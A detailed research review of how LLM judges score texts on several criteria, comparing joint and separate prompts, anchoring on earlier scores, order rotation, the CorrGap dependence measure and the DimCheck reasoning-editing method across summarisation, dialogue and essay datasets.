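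| Judge | Change in mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 |

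Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, but the drop was tiny for Llama 3.3 70B, and Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear effect. Model size doesn't explain these differences, since the smallest Llama model had the largest shift in its family. The drop also varied by task, averaging 0.322 for summarisation and 0.338 for factual answers, but only 0.047 for code review.

Earlier scores strengthen the correlation between criteria only if a higher earlier score leads to a higher later one. If any earlier score lowered the next one by 0.4, whatever its value, the average would fall but the correlation wouldn't change. The evidence on whether higher scores raise later ones is thin. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 for one creative-writing answer. Including the prior-score block moved almost all the probability from a first digit of 5 to a first digit of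 4, but the value of the prior score made almost no difference. For one summarisation answer, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's score by 0.27, which resembles the influence that would make scores in a joint reply rise and fall together.

The setup also differs from a joint prompt because the prior score was presented as an earlier grade for the whole answer, while a joint reply contains the model's own score for a different quality. All the prior scores were below 4, so the experiment can't show whether a high score would raise the next one. The prior-score prompt also contained a revision note and an attempt number, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the score. On the creative-writing answer, the revision note alone lowered GPT-4.1's mean from 5.00 to 4.80, and the note, attempt number and prior score together lowered it to 4.36.

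A model can be more likely to keep an earlier answer when the prompt presents it as the model's own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice supposedly from another model and let it choose again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the second prompt showed its first answer, and 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid it. When the first answer was attributed to another model, Gemma switched about a third of the time whether or not that answer was visible.

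This suggests that a score the judge wrote itself could have a stronger influence than the ones Kapetanovic and colleagues planted. But Kumaran and colleagues asked the same question twice, so a model had to keep its answer to stay consistent. A joint prompt asks about a different criterion each time, so a model can score a summary 2 for coherence and 5 for consistency without contradicting itself. The models also abandoned a wrong answer 74.5% of the time when they were asked which of two numbers was even and the prompt displayed the wrong number as their own answer.

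A direct test would keep the joint prompt fixed, write different coherence scores into the start of the model's reply, and measure how much the consistency score changes. None of these experiments did that, so the size of the effect in an ordinary joint reply is unknown.

### When an earlier score could help

An earlier score may improve a later one. Stureborg and colleagues raise the possibility that joint scoring resembles multi-task learning, where learning several related tasks together can improve performance on each. In principle, the model could work out anything the earlier score conveys from the text itself, but it has limited computation for each token, and having the score in the prompt or output may reduce how much it needs to do. If it has just scored a summary 1 for consistency because of an invented goal, it should more easily notice when scoring relevance that the goal isn't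 important content from the article either. If the 1 was a mistake, the same mechanism spreads the mistake to the relevance score.

The best numerical evidence for the optimistic view comes from models trained to score essays. In *Autoregressive Score Generation for Multi-trait Essay Scoring*, Do, Kim and Lee (2024) trained T5, an older and much smaller language model, on school essays with human scores for up to eleven traits. One version generated scores in order from narrow traits, such as voice, to the overall score, and another used the reverse order. They also trained eleven separate models, one for each trait. Average weighted kappa with the human scores was 0.695 for the narrow-to-overall order, 0.686 for the reverse order and 0.683 for the separate models.

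Do and colleagues conclude that later traits benefit from the scores before them. The overall score fits this, since its kappa was 0.754 when it came last in the original sequence and 0.739 when it came first in the reversed one. But kappa for voice was higher when it came first in the original sequence (0.570) than when it followed ten other scores in the reversed one (0.562). Every trait did better in the original sequence, even those that had fewer scores before them there. The single model was also trained on the scores for all traits, which could explain why it outperformed the separate models even if the earlier scores in its replies made no difference.

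These models are also trained on thousands of essays with human scores, so they can learn how much a low score for organisation should lower the expected score for content. A prompted judge has to rely on whatever association between the criteria it picked up elsewhere, which could be much too strong. Essay researchers still train models to write trait scores in a fixed order, as in *Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026). But I don't think results from trained essay scorers are a good reason to expect joint prompts to improve a prompted judge.

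### Rotating the order and averaging

If the order of criteria affects the scores, an obvious remedy is to average the scores from several orders. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* with six open-weight judges, two sizes each of GPT-OSS, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3. The judges scored summaries from SummEval on four criteria and 96 stories from HANNA, a collection of rated stories, on six criteria. The prompt asked for scores without explanations.

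Xu and colleagues compared each text's scores across criterion positions for every combination of judge and criterion, and found that position had a significant effect in 58 of 60 cases. The gap between a criterion's highest- and lowest-scoring positions averaged between 0.21 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest gap was 0.80 points. For instance, the smaller Qwen model scored a story's engagement 0.52 points above its average when engagement came first and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. The pattern differed from model to model, so no single order is safe for all judges.

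These gaps show that when a joint prompt lists its criteria in a fixed order, the scores depend partly on that arbitrary order. The gaps don't measure anchoring alone, because moving a criterion changes both which scores come before it and where it appears in the instructions.

To balance the orders, Xu and colleagues used every rotation of the list and every rotation of the reversed list. For four criteria A, B, C and D, that gives eight orders:

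| Rotations of the list | Rotations of the reversed list |
|---|---|
| A B C D | D C B A |
| B C D A | C B A D |
| C D A B | B A D C |
| D A B C | A D C B |

Across all eight orders, each criterion appears twice in every position. A comes before B in three of the four rotations on the left, so the reversed half is needed to ensure that A precedes B as often as B precedes A.

Scores averaged over these orders agreed better with human ratings than scores from repeating one fixed order the same number of times, but usually only slightly. The average Pearson correlation rose in all 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by 0.006 to 0.090, and the rise was statistically significant in six. GPT-OSS-20B improved most, from 0.201 to 0.290 on the stories. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones, differing by at most 0.02.

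Some of that gain probably comes from averaging rather than from balancing the order. At temperature 0, the judges' default setting in the study, repeating a fixed order gives nearly the same reply each time, so the average of eight replies is hardly better than one. Changing the order varies the replies, and averaging them reduces noise even if order has no systematic effect. Repeating the fixed order at a higher temperature would have been a fairer comparison.

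Rotation also doesn't remove the influence between criteria. The coherence score affects the consistency score in half the replies, and the reverse happens in the other half, so the averaged scores may still correlate too strongly. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues had the judges score the same two datasets one criterion at a time, but those prompts also asked for written feedback and described every point on the scale. The results therefore don't show whether rotation works as well as separate scoring. With four criteria, the full set of orders needs eight calls and separate scoring needs four, so full rotation is hard to justify unless it is clearly more accurate. Using a few random orders would take fewer calls.

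### Reasoning before each score

The other remedy is to have the model analyse the text on each criterion before it scores that criterion. The consistency score then depends on a fresh comparison with the article as well as on the coherence score. However, the coherence analysis also remains in the context, and a remark there about muddled sentences could affect the consistency score just as a low coherence score could.

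Research outside text evaluation suggests that some models may be less prone to anchoring than others. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) mentioned a number to models before asking them factual questions and estimates, such as the number of fjords in Norway. They found a clear effect on 22% to 61% of questions, depending on the model. Two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, had the lowest rates, at 22% and 25%. But these models also differ from the others in size and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

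Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a reasoning instruction and a warning on one summarisation answer, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The reasoning instruction was to analyse each criterion in the scoring guide separately, with evidence, before giving the overall score. The warning was to disregard prior scores and revision notes.

| Instruction | Mean without prior score | Mean with prior score | Change | Effect of one extra point in the prior score |
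|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | +0.267 |
| Reasoning | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | +0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

Neither instruction reduced the overall drop. Reasoning widened it, because the score without a prior rose while the score with one hardly moved. The last column matters more for a joint prompt. There, reasoning nearly doubled the influence of the prior score's value, and the warning removed it. These results come from one answer and one judge, so they are weak evidence for either instruction. Feuer and colleagues told their judges not to mix criteria and still found correlations above 0.93, so warnings don't reliably separate criteria in joint prompts.

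Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, tested a joint prompt that asked for reasoning before each score. The model wrote an analysis and then a score for each criterion in turn, and was told to evaluate each one independently. Li and Chaturvedi compared this with separate calls that also asked for an analysis before the score, using news summaries, dialogue, stories and summaries of reviews.

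Their measure, CorrGap, uses texts whose quality is uneven. For each criterion, it splits the texts into those that people rated about as well on this criterion as on the others, and those that people rated much better or worse on it. It then takes the difference between the judge's agreement with people in the two groups. A judge whose consistency scores depend partly on fluency should do worse on texts where the two diverge, so a larger gap suggests more dependence between criteria. These are the averages over the four tasks, in hundredths of a correlation:

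| Judge | Separate calls with analysis | Joint prompt with analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3 | 18.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4 | 20.5 |

The joint prompt was clearly worse for Qwen, slightly better for Gemma and about the same for Llama. So joint scoring can add dependence between criteria even when the judge analyses each criterion first, but it doesn't always. Li and Chaturvedi didn't test a joint prompt without the analyses, so the small differences for Llama and Gemma could mean that the analyses offset the influence of earlier scores, or that these two models were never very sensitive to earlier scores.

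## Why separate prompts do not guarantee independent scores

With separate prompts, the model doesn't see the scores for other criteria, but it still reads the whole text. Even when it is asked to judge only a summary's relevance, clumsy sentences and factual errors can lower the score.

Li and Chaturvedi give an example in which Llama 3.3 70B judged the relevance of a summary about a football coach, Ze Maria. Most of the model's analysis was about content, such as the missing reason for the coach's second sacking. But the model also wrote that the summary "lacks a clear narrative flow", a criticism of coherence that could lower the relevance score.

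If the prompt asks for only a number, as G-Eval's prompts do, a general impression of the text can affect the score without leaving a trace. One way to look for this effect is to change the criterion and keep the text the same. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark whose criteria come from clinicians. Qwen2.5 7B judged whether a chatbot's reply met one criterion, then whether it met a reversed version of that criterion. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of pairs when Gemma had written the replies and in 32.2% when Llama had.

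Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, since a reply that never mentions a drug fails both "recommends the drug" and "advises against the drug". But when Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and replaced a reply written to meet it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. These figures show that a prompt with one criterion doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it, but Qwen2.5 7B is a small, old model, so they don't show how often a current judge ignores its criterion.

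Vague definitions can make separate scores less independent. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) compares the fluency instructions in three papers that tested LLM evaluators on SummEval. One paper used SummEval's definition but labelled the lowest score "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder. Another gave no definition and asked which of two summaries was "more fluent relative to the passage". A model could reasonably take that to mean it should compare each summary with the article, even though fluency can be judged without it.

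### Damaging one quality at a time

The most direct evidence comes from damaging one quality of a text and checking which scores fall. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this for 11 criteria in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG stands for natural language generation). They first read about 300 papers to define the criteria as clearly as possible, and arranged them in a tree. For example, readability covers fluency, coherence and simplicity, and fluency covers grammaticality.

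They then took 1,000 good texts, including news summaries, dialogue summaries and paraphrases, and damaged each one in 18 ways. Each kind of damage should lower the scores for one criterion and the broader criteria that include it, without changing the others. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, a smaller model trained for evaluation, scored the texts from 1 to 5 on one criterion per prompt, writing an analysis before each rating.

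The table shows some of the average drops in GPT-3.5's scores. Bold marks the criterion the damage was meant to affect. Non-hallucination means that the text adds nothing that can't be verified from the source, and non-contradiction means that nothing in the text conflicts with the source.

| Damage | Grammaticality | Coherence | Non-hallucination | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | 1.16 | 0.48 | 1.22 |
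| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | **0.15** | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Unverifiable details added | 0.41 | 0.22 | **2.17** | 1.18 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.41 | **3.68** |

When a text contained conflicting facts, GPT-3.5 scored it 2.78 points lower on grammaticality and 2.80 lower on fluency, although the sentences were still grammatical. Conflicting facts also lowered the coherence score by 2.91 points, while putting the sentences in the wrong order lowered it by only 0.15, even though sentence order is part of coherence.

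Not every error spread across criteria this way. Unverifiable details hardly affected coherence scores, and spelling mistakes affected grammaticality scores much more than scores for criteria unrelated to the writing itself. The model could distinguish the criteria to some extent, but not when the text contained a blatant contradiction or a lot of bad grammar.

Hu and colleagues also asked 40 annotators which criteria each kind of damage should affect. With the most detailed definitions, their majority answers matched the expected pattern in 94.4% of cases. But this check covered only four of the source texts, and GPT-4 wrote most of the damaged versions, so some may contain more damage than intended.

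GPT-4 detected the intended damage more reliably than GPT-3.5, but its scores on unrelated criteria also moved more. Prometheus did worst on both counts. All three models are old, and the exact score drops probably don't carry over to current ones. Still, the GPT-4 result suggests that a judge that is better at finding errors may not be better at assigning them to the right criterion.

Clearer definitions helped only partly. Hu and colleagues tried five versions of each definition, from just the criterion's name to a description of every score. With less detail, GPT-3.5's scores for different criteria became more alike, but longer definitions didn't consistently reduce the unwanted drops. The drops persisted even when the prompt left the criterion blank. Whatever the prompt asks for, the model seems to partly apply a default standard of good text, in which grammar and factual agreement matter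 a lot.

### Scores that match the wrong human ratings

Confusion also appears on undamaged texts. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a multitrait-multimethod table, a tool from psychology that shows how several raters' scores for several qualities correlate. Two raters' scores for the same quality should correlate more strongly than scores for different qualities.

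They ran G-Eval, with its separate prompts, on SummEval. This is how GPT-4's average scores for 17 summarisation systems matched the experts' ratings, measured by Kendall correlation:

| GPT-4's score for | Experts: coherence | Experts: consistency | Experts: fluency | Experts: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Consistency | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Fluency | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
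| Relevance | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

GPT-4's consistency and relevance scores each matched the experts' ratings for the same criterion more closely than their ratings for any other. Its coherence score matched their fluency and relevance ratings better than their coherence ratings, and its fluency score matched their relevance ratings best.

The 17 systems form only 136 pairs, and the difference between 0.65 and 0.75 amounts to ordering about seven pairs differently, so no single comparison in the table means much. Noisy human ratings could also explain part of the fluency result, because the experts agreed less on fluency (0.40 to 0.63) than on coherence (0.69 to 0.81). But that noise doesn't explain why GPT-4's coherence score matched the fluency ratings better than the more reliable coherence ratings.

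The experts' ratings overlap too. When Xiao and colleagues fitted a statistical model with one underlying factor for each criterion, the factors for coherence and relevance correlated at 0.86. They suspect that the experts were partly rating the same thing under two names. If so, an evaluator that separated the two criteria properly would agree less with the experts.

### How CorrGap works

A table of correlations can't reveal dependence if the judge's scores match the right human ratings best but are still somewhat swayed by other qualities. CorrGap, introduced above, can, because it compares the judge's accuracy on texts of even and uneven quality. It needs human scores for every criterion, and the full calculation for one target criterion, such as consistency, is as follows:

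1. Convert every human score to a percentile among all the texts. This puts the criteria on the same footing, since a 4 may be a low score for fluency and a high one for relevance.
2. For each text $t$, calculate the distance between its percentile on the target criterion and its average percentile on the others:

$$\Delta_t = \left|\,P_{\text{target}}(t) - \operatorname{mean}\big(P_{\text{other}}(t)\big)\,\right|$$

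3. Take all the texts with the same human score on the target criterion. Put the half with the larger distances in an uneven group and the rest in an even group. Repeat this for every score level.
4. Correlate the judge's scores with the human scores in each group, and take the difference:

$$\text{CorrGap} = \left|\,r_{\text{even}} - r_{\text{uneven}}\,\right|$$

In this invented example, a judge scores eight summaries for consistency, and fluency is the only other criterion. A score's percentile is the percentage of summaries with a lower score plus half the percentage with the same score, so a 2 is at the 25th percentile and a 4 is at the 75th.

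| Summary | Human consistency | Human fluency | Distance | Group | Judge's consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 | Even | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | Even | 2 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 50 | Uneven | 2 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 50 | Uneven | 4 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 0 | Even | 4 |
| F | 4 | 4 | 0 | Even | 5 |
| G | 4 | 2 | 50 | Uneven | 3 |
| H | 4 | 2 | 50 | Uneven | 5 |

This example counts only pairs that people scored differently for consistency, to keep the arithmetic simple. The even group has four such pairs (A and E, A and F, B and E, B and F), and the judge orders all of them correctly, so its agreement is 1. The uneven group also has four. The judge orders three correctly but ranks D, which is fluent and inaccurate, above G, which is clumsy and accurate. Its agreement in the uneven group is therefore (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5, and CorrGap is 0.5. The judge's agreement over all eight summaries is 0.81,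 which looks fine but doesn't show the difference between the two groups.

The third step matters because the spread of human scores affects any correlation. Without that step, most of the uneven group might have the same human score for consistency, and the correlation there would be low even for an excellent judge.

A CorrGap above zero can also arise by chance, particularly because the formula ignores the direction of the difference. Li and Chaturvedi therefore re-split the texts at random 1,000 times, keeping the score levels balanced, and checked whether the real split produced an unusually large difference.

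### Testing the measure

If CorrGap works, it should be small for an evaluator that has little chance to use the wrong evidence. Li and Chaturvedi tested this with FactScore, which breaks a summary into short factual statements and calculates the share that the article supports. Clumsy wording or poor order should hardly affect that share. On SummEval's consistency ratings, FactScore's CorrGap was 0.050 to 0.059 across three underlying models and never statistically significant. When the same models instead analysed the summary and then rated its consistency, the gaps were 0.120 to 0.224, all significant. Without the balancing in step 3, CorrGap wrongly flagged FactScore with two of the three models.

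They also made artificial judges by altering the human scores. Some alterations were random. Biased alterations raised a text's score if people had rated it better on the remaining criteria, and lowered it otherwise. The average p-value was 24% when all the alterations were random, 4.7% when a third of the scores had the biased alteration, and 0.1% when all of them did.

CorrGap can therefore detect dependence, but less reliably on some datasets. On the smallest, with 140 summaries of reviews, the average p-value was still 14.6% when a third of the scores were biased. The 24% average for purely random alterations is also well below the 50% or so expected when there is no dependence to find, so the test may produce somewhat too many false positives.

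### Results across models and prompts

Li and Chaturvedi measured CorrGap for ten models on the same four tasks as in their joint-scoring test. They had the models score one criterion at a time, using three styles of prompt: G-Eval, analyse-then-rate and debate. In debate, one copy of the model grades the text while another criticises the grade. They tested seven of the models with all three styles.

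Every combination of model and prompt had a significant gap on at least one criterion. On SummEval, 22 of the 24 combinations had significant gaps on all four criteria. In every significant gap, the judge agreed with people less on the uneven texts, as one would expect if other qualities affect its scores.

The larger model in a family wasn't reliably less dependent. In this table of average gaps over the four tasks, in hundredths of a correlation, the smaller model is before each arrow:

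| Model family | G-Eval | Analyse-then-rate | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B → 70B | 14.2 → 15.5 | 16.6 → 18.3 | 11.9 → 17.9 |
| Gemma, 12B → 27B | 17.8 → 18.3 | 16.8 → 16.1 | 16.1 → 13.5 |
| Qwen, 14B → 32B | 20.3 → 16.7 | 18.7 → 16.4 | 19.1 → 16.2 |

CorrGap grew with model size for Llama, shrank for Qwen and had no consistent trend for Gemma. The gap is only meaningful alongside the judge's agreement with people. A judge that scored at random would have a CorrGap near zero because it would agree with people equally poorly on both groups of texts. The smaller Llama model had the smallest gap in the table, 11.9 under debate, but its agreement with people there was only 0.214.

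GPT-5.4 Mini did best on the two measures together, with an average agreement of 0.433 and a gap of 15.0 under analyse-then-rate. But its gap on SummEval was 20.3 and was significant for every criterion.

With separate scoring, the gaps averaged over Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B ranged from 1.5 for engagingness in dialogue to 34.2 for the fluency of news summaries. The large fluency gap is surprising because fluency seems the easiest of SummEval's criteria to judge in isolation. Switching to joint scoring changed the three models' average gaps by at most 4.1 points, so most of the dependence is present even when the context contains no other scores.

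### Could the human scores explain the gap?

Uneven texts may be harder to judge. A summary with excellent prose and wrong facts may take more care to score than one that is bad throughout, so a judge could do worse on it without mixing up the criteria. The human scores for these texts might also be less reliable. If a rater accidentally gives a summary the wrong consistency score, that score is likely to differ from the summary's other scores and so place it in the uneven group. That group would then contain more errors in the human scores, which would lower every judge's agreement with them.

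To check, Li and Chaturvedi compared how well the annotators agreed with one another in the two groups. Agreement was similar, which is evidence against both explanations. The FactScore result is further evidence against them, because difficult texts or bad human scores should have hurt FactScore's performance too, at least on consistency.

They also take the similar agreement as a sign that halo among the annotators is unlikely to explain the gap, since it would probably affect different people to different extents. This argument is less convincing, because if all the annotators let good prose raise their consistency scores by about the same amount, they would agree with one another and still be wrong. Sunkavalli did find halo in human scores, with a residual value of 0.48 for the Brazilian essays, although such values depend heavily on how the analysis is set up.

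However, a halo effect shared by the judge and the annotators could make CorrGap too small instead of too large, because a judge with the same bias as the annotators would appear accurate. CorrGap is good evidence that dependence exists, but its exact size is unreliable where the human ratings of different criteria are not independent either, as Xiao and colleagues found for coherence and relevance.

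### Editing the reasoning

If irrelevant remarks in the analysis affect the score, removing them should help. Li and Chaturvedi's method, DimCheck, starts with an ordinary call in which the model analyses the text and then rates it. The model then receives its analysis again, with the definitions of the target criterion and one other criterion, and deletes any evidence that is relevant to the other criterion but not to the target. It repeats this for each remaining criterion. If the analysis has changed, the model reads the text and the edited analysis and gives a new score.

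In one example, Qwen3 32B scored a story's relevance to its writing prompt, which was about a woman in blue whom the narrator keeps seeing on family holidays. The analysis included a fair point about relevance, that the story failed to explain the sightings, but also complaints that the story lacked a clear narrative structure and jumped between disjointed events. The model gave the story a 2. After DimCheck deleted the remarks about structure, the score rose to 3, the same as the human score.

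Such remarks are common. Depending on the model, DimCheck edited between 56% and 84% of the analyses. Annotators checked its choices on 60 pairs of analyses, each containing one that DimCheck had flagged and one that it had not. Most annotators agreed with DimCheck in 95% of cases for Llama and 85% for Gemma and Qwen.

Li and Chaturvedi compared DimCheck with several simpler remedies:

- The prompt defines the other criteria and tells the model not to base its score on them.
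- In self-reflection, the model checks whether other criteria affected its evaluation and revises the score if they did.
- In self-consistency, the model evaluates the text five times and the most common score wins.

The table has the average CorrGap over the four tasks, with average agreement with people in brackets, both in hundredths:

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
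| Analyse-then-rate | 18.3 (41.5) | 16.1 (40.4) | 16.4 (40.7) |
| Ignore other criteria | 18.6 (42.0) | 16.3 (40.8) | 16.1 (37.8) |
| Self-reflection | 18.7 (39.9) | 16.3 (36.8) | 15.8 (38.4) |
| Self-consistency | 18.8 (42.5) | 16.8 (41.9) | 17.0 (41.3) |
| DimCheck | 16.4 (42.0) | 14.2 (40.3) | 13.9 (40.4) |

Telling the model to ignore other criteria made almost no difference to the gap. Hu and colleagues similarly found that none of the measures they tried with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (explicit instructions, a self-check and the definitions of other criteria) produced a generally significant improvement. Self-reflection lowered agreement with people for all three models. Self-consistency raised agreement but left the gap slightly larger. This makes sense if repeated sampling removes random errors and the influence of other criteria is systematic.

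Li and Chaturvedi also tried CheckEval, which replaces the rating with a set of yes-or-no questions about the criterion. They tested it only on SummEval and Topical-Chat because people have to write the initial questions. On the SummEval summaries, the gap shrank for all three models, for example from 30.0 to 25.3 for Llama. On the Topical-Chat dialogues, it grew for all three, and agreement with people fell by 7 to 9 points. Narrower questions therefore don't reliably prevent dependence either.

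DimCheck is the only one of these methods that reduced the average gap for every model without a noticeable loss of agreement. On the uneven texts, where dependence does the most harm, it raised agreement by 0.9 to 1.4 points. But these gains are small, and 85 to 90% of the original gap remains. Although DimCheck edited most of the analyses, only 8 to 10% of the scores changed. The stray remarks may mostly result from a general impression that the model still forms when it rereads the text to give its new score.

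The editing also takes much more computation. With four criteria, each score requires one call for the analysis, three for the edits and often one more for the new score, so a summary can take 20 calls instead of 4. For Llama 3.3 70B on SummEval, the original evaluation took about 20 minutes on four graphics processors, and the editing took about 120. Li and Chaturvedi cut the editing to about 20 minutes on one processor by training Llama 3.1 8B to make all the deletions in a single step, and the results were close to those of the full method.

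## Which format agrees better with people on summaries and dialogue

Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt leaves much of the dependence between criteria in place, so it may not bring the scores any closer to human ratings. A few studies have tested this by running the same model on the same texts in both formats. Most of the differences are small, and which format agrees better with people depends on the model and the dataset.

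### News summaries, chat and stories

Li and Chaturvedi ran the only one of these comparisons that includes news summaries, using Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. In both formats, they asked the models for an analysis before each score. Each separate prompt contained one criterion's definition and numbered evaluation steps, and the joint prompt contained all the definitions and steps, one criterion after another. For SummEval, the order was relevance, consistency, coherence, then fluency.

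The table shows agreement with people (Kendall correlation) and CorrGap, the drop in agreement on texts of uneven quality. Both are averages over four criteria, in hundredths. The number before each arrow is for separate scoring and the number after it is for joint scoring.

| Judge | SummEval: agreement | SummEval: CorrGap | Topical-Chat: agreement | Topical-Chat: CorrGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
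| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1 → 41.4 | 30.0 → 28.6 | 53.3 → 53.5 | 13.1 → 13.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.1 → 43.0 | 26.3 → 23.6 | 51.1 → 47.6 | 10.7 → 12.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 41.8 → 42.2 | 25.3 → 29.1 | 49.1 → 52.0 | 10.1 → 17.2 |

Llama's agreement with people fell by 4.7 on the news summaries, the largest change in the test. An article's 16 summaries form 120 pairs, so if there were no ties, a drop of that size would mean that Llama put about three more pairs per article in the wrong order.

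On the HANNA stories, joint scoring did better for Llama (34.6 to 37.2) and Gemma (28.7 to 32.3) and made no real difference for Qwen (34.3 to 34.1). On the summaries of reviews, it raised Llama's agreement by 1.4 and lowered Gemma's and Qwen's by about 2, but that dataset has only 140 summaries. Joint scoring therefore came out ahead in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset and behind in the other six. The averages over the four datasets are almost the same:

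| Judge | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 40.4 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 40.7 | 40.9 |

Li and Chaturvedi don't report a significance test for these differences. Each score came from one reply sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so a rerun would change the figures somewhat. For comparison, taking the most common of five separate scores raised agreement on SummEval by 1.2 to 2.6. The differences for Gemma and Qwen on SummEval are smaller than that, while Llama's is clearly larger.

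The CorrGap results are more consistent within each model. Joint scoring increased Qwen's gap on all four datasets, and on Topical-Chat the number of criteria with a significant gap rose from one to four. Joint scoring reduced Gemma's gap on three datasets. The joint prompt therefore probably made Qwen's scores for different criteria more dependent on each other, but Qwen's average agreement with people was no lower than with separate prompts.

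### Three newer judges on dialogue

Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in both formats on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, from 1,021 texts. Both formats used the same wording for the criteria and the same shuffled order for the answer options. The joint prompt put the criteria before the text, and the model had to explain each verdict. All three models could also reason before replying, unlike the GPT-4 judge that Stureborg and colleagues had asked to give its scores first.

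A verdict counted as correct only if it exactly matched the human label. When several people had rated a text on a scale, the label was the average of their ratings, rounded to the nearest level.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared the formats for each judge on each of nine datasets, which makes 27 comparisons. They resampled the texts 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in each difference, and sorted the results as follows:

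- Four comparisons showed a significant difference, meaning that the 95% interval excluded zero.
- Sixteen were at parity, meaning that the 90% interval lay within 5 points of zero. They chose the 5-point margin after the fact.
- Seven were inconclusive, because the interval included zero but was too wide for parity.

Joint scoring was more accurate in 13 of the 27 comparisons, less accurate in 11 and tied in three. With so many comparisons, a few should look significant by chance. After the main correction for this, only two differences were significant, both on essays.

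Four of the datasets contain dialogue. FED-Turn and the two USR sets (Topical-Chat and PersonaChat) have ratings of single replies, and FED-Dialogue has ratings of whole conversations. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from separate to joint scoring, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| Dataset | Texts | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
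| FED-Turn | 75 | +3.0 (−0.5 to +6.5) | +0.5 (−2.2 to +3.0) | −1.3 (−4.3 to +1.5) |
| FED-Dialogue | 25 | 0.0 (−4.7 to +5.1) | −2.6 (−7.0 to +1.7) | +3.0 (−2.6 to +8.9) |
| USR, Topical-Chat | 72 | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.9) | 0.0 (−2.8 to +2.8) | +1.5 (−2.4 to +5.3) |
| USR, PersonaChat | 60 | −2.7 (−6.0 to +0.7) | −2.3 (−5.0 to 0.0) | −0.3 (−4.7 to +4.0) |

None of the twelve changes is larger than 3 points, and none is significant. Seven are at parity and five are inconclusive. The samples are small, so some real differences could still be several points. For instance, DeepSeek's joint accuracy on whole conversations could be almost 9 points higher than its separate accuracy or almost 3 points lower. But the twelve changes go in both directions and average −0.2 points, so neither format shows a general advantage on dialogue.

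PersonaChat is the only dialogue set where no judge was more accurate with joint scoring. Even there, the result depends on the measure, because DeepSeek's accuracy fell by 0.3 points while its weighted kappa rose from 0.42 to 0.51. On Topical-Chat, Luna lost 1.1 points with joint scoring over all the criteria but gained 1.4 points on those with more than two levels.

DeepSeek's 1.5-point gain in accuracy from joint scoring on Topical-Chat covers only the pairs it scored in both the joint and separate runs. It declined to give a verdict 16 times in the joint runs and once in the separate runs, and one other joint reply was incomplete.

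### Essays, assistant replies and checklists

The significant differences are all on other kinds of text. ELLIPSE contains essays by learners of English, with human scores on six traits. HelpSteer2 contains replies from AI assistants. LFQA contains answers by ChatGPT and Reddit users to questions from a Reddit forum. RiceChem (students' chemistry answers) and HealthBench have yes-or-no checklists. These are the changes in accuracy with joint scoring:

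| Dataset | Texts | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | 258 | **+5.9** | **+6.1** | −1.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 90 | 0.0 | **−4.5** | +2.5 |
| LFQA | 120 | **−5.3** | −1.4 | +2.6 |
| RiceChem | 121 | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| HealthBench | 200 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

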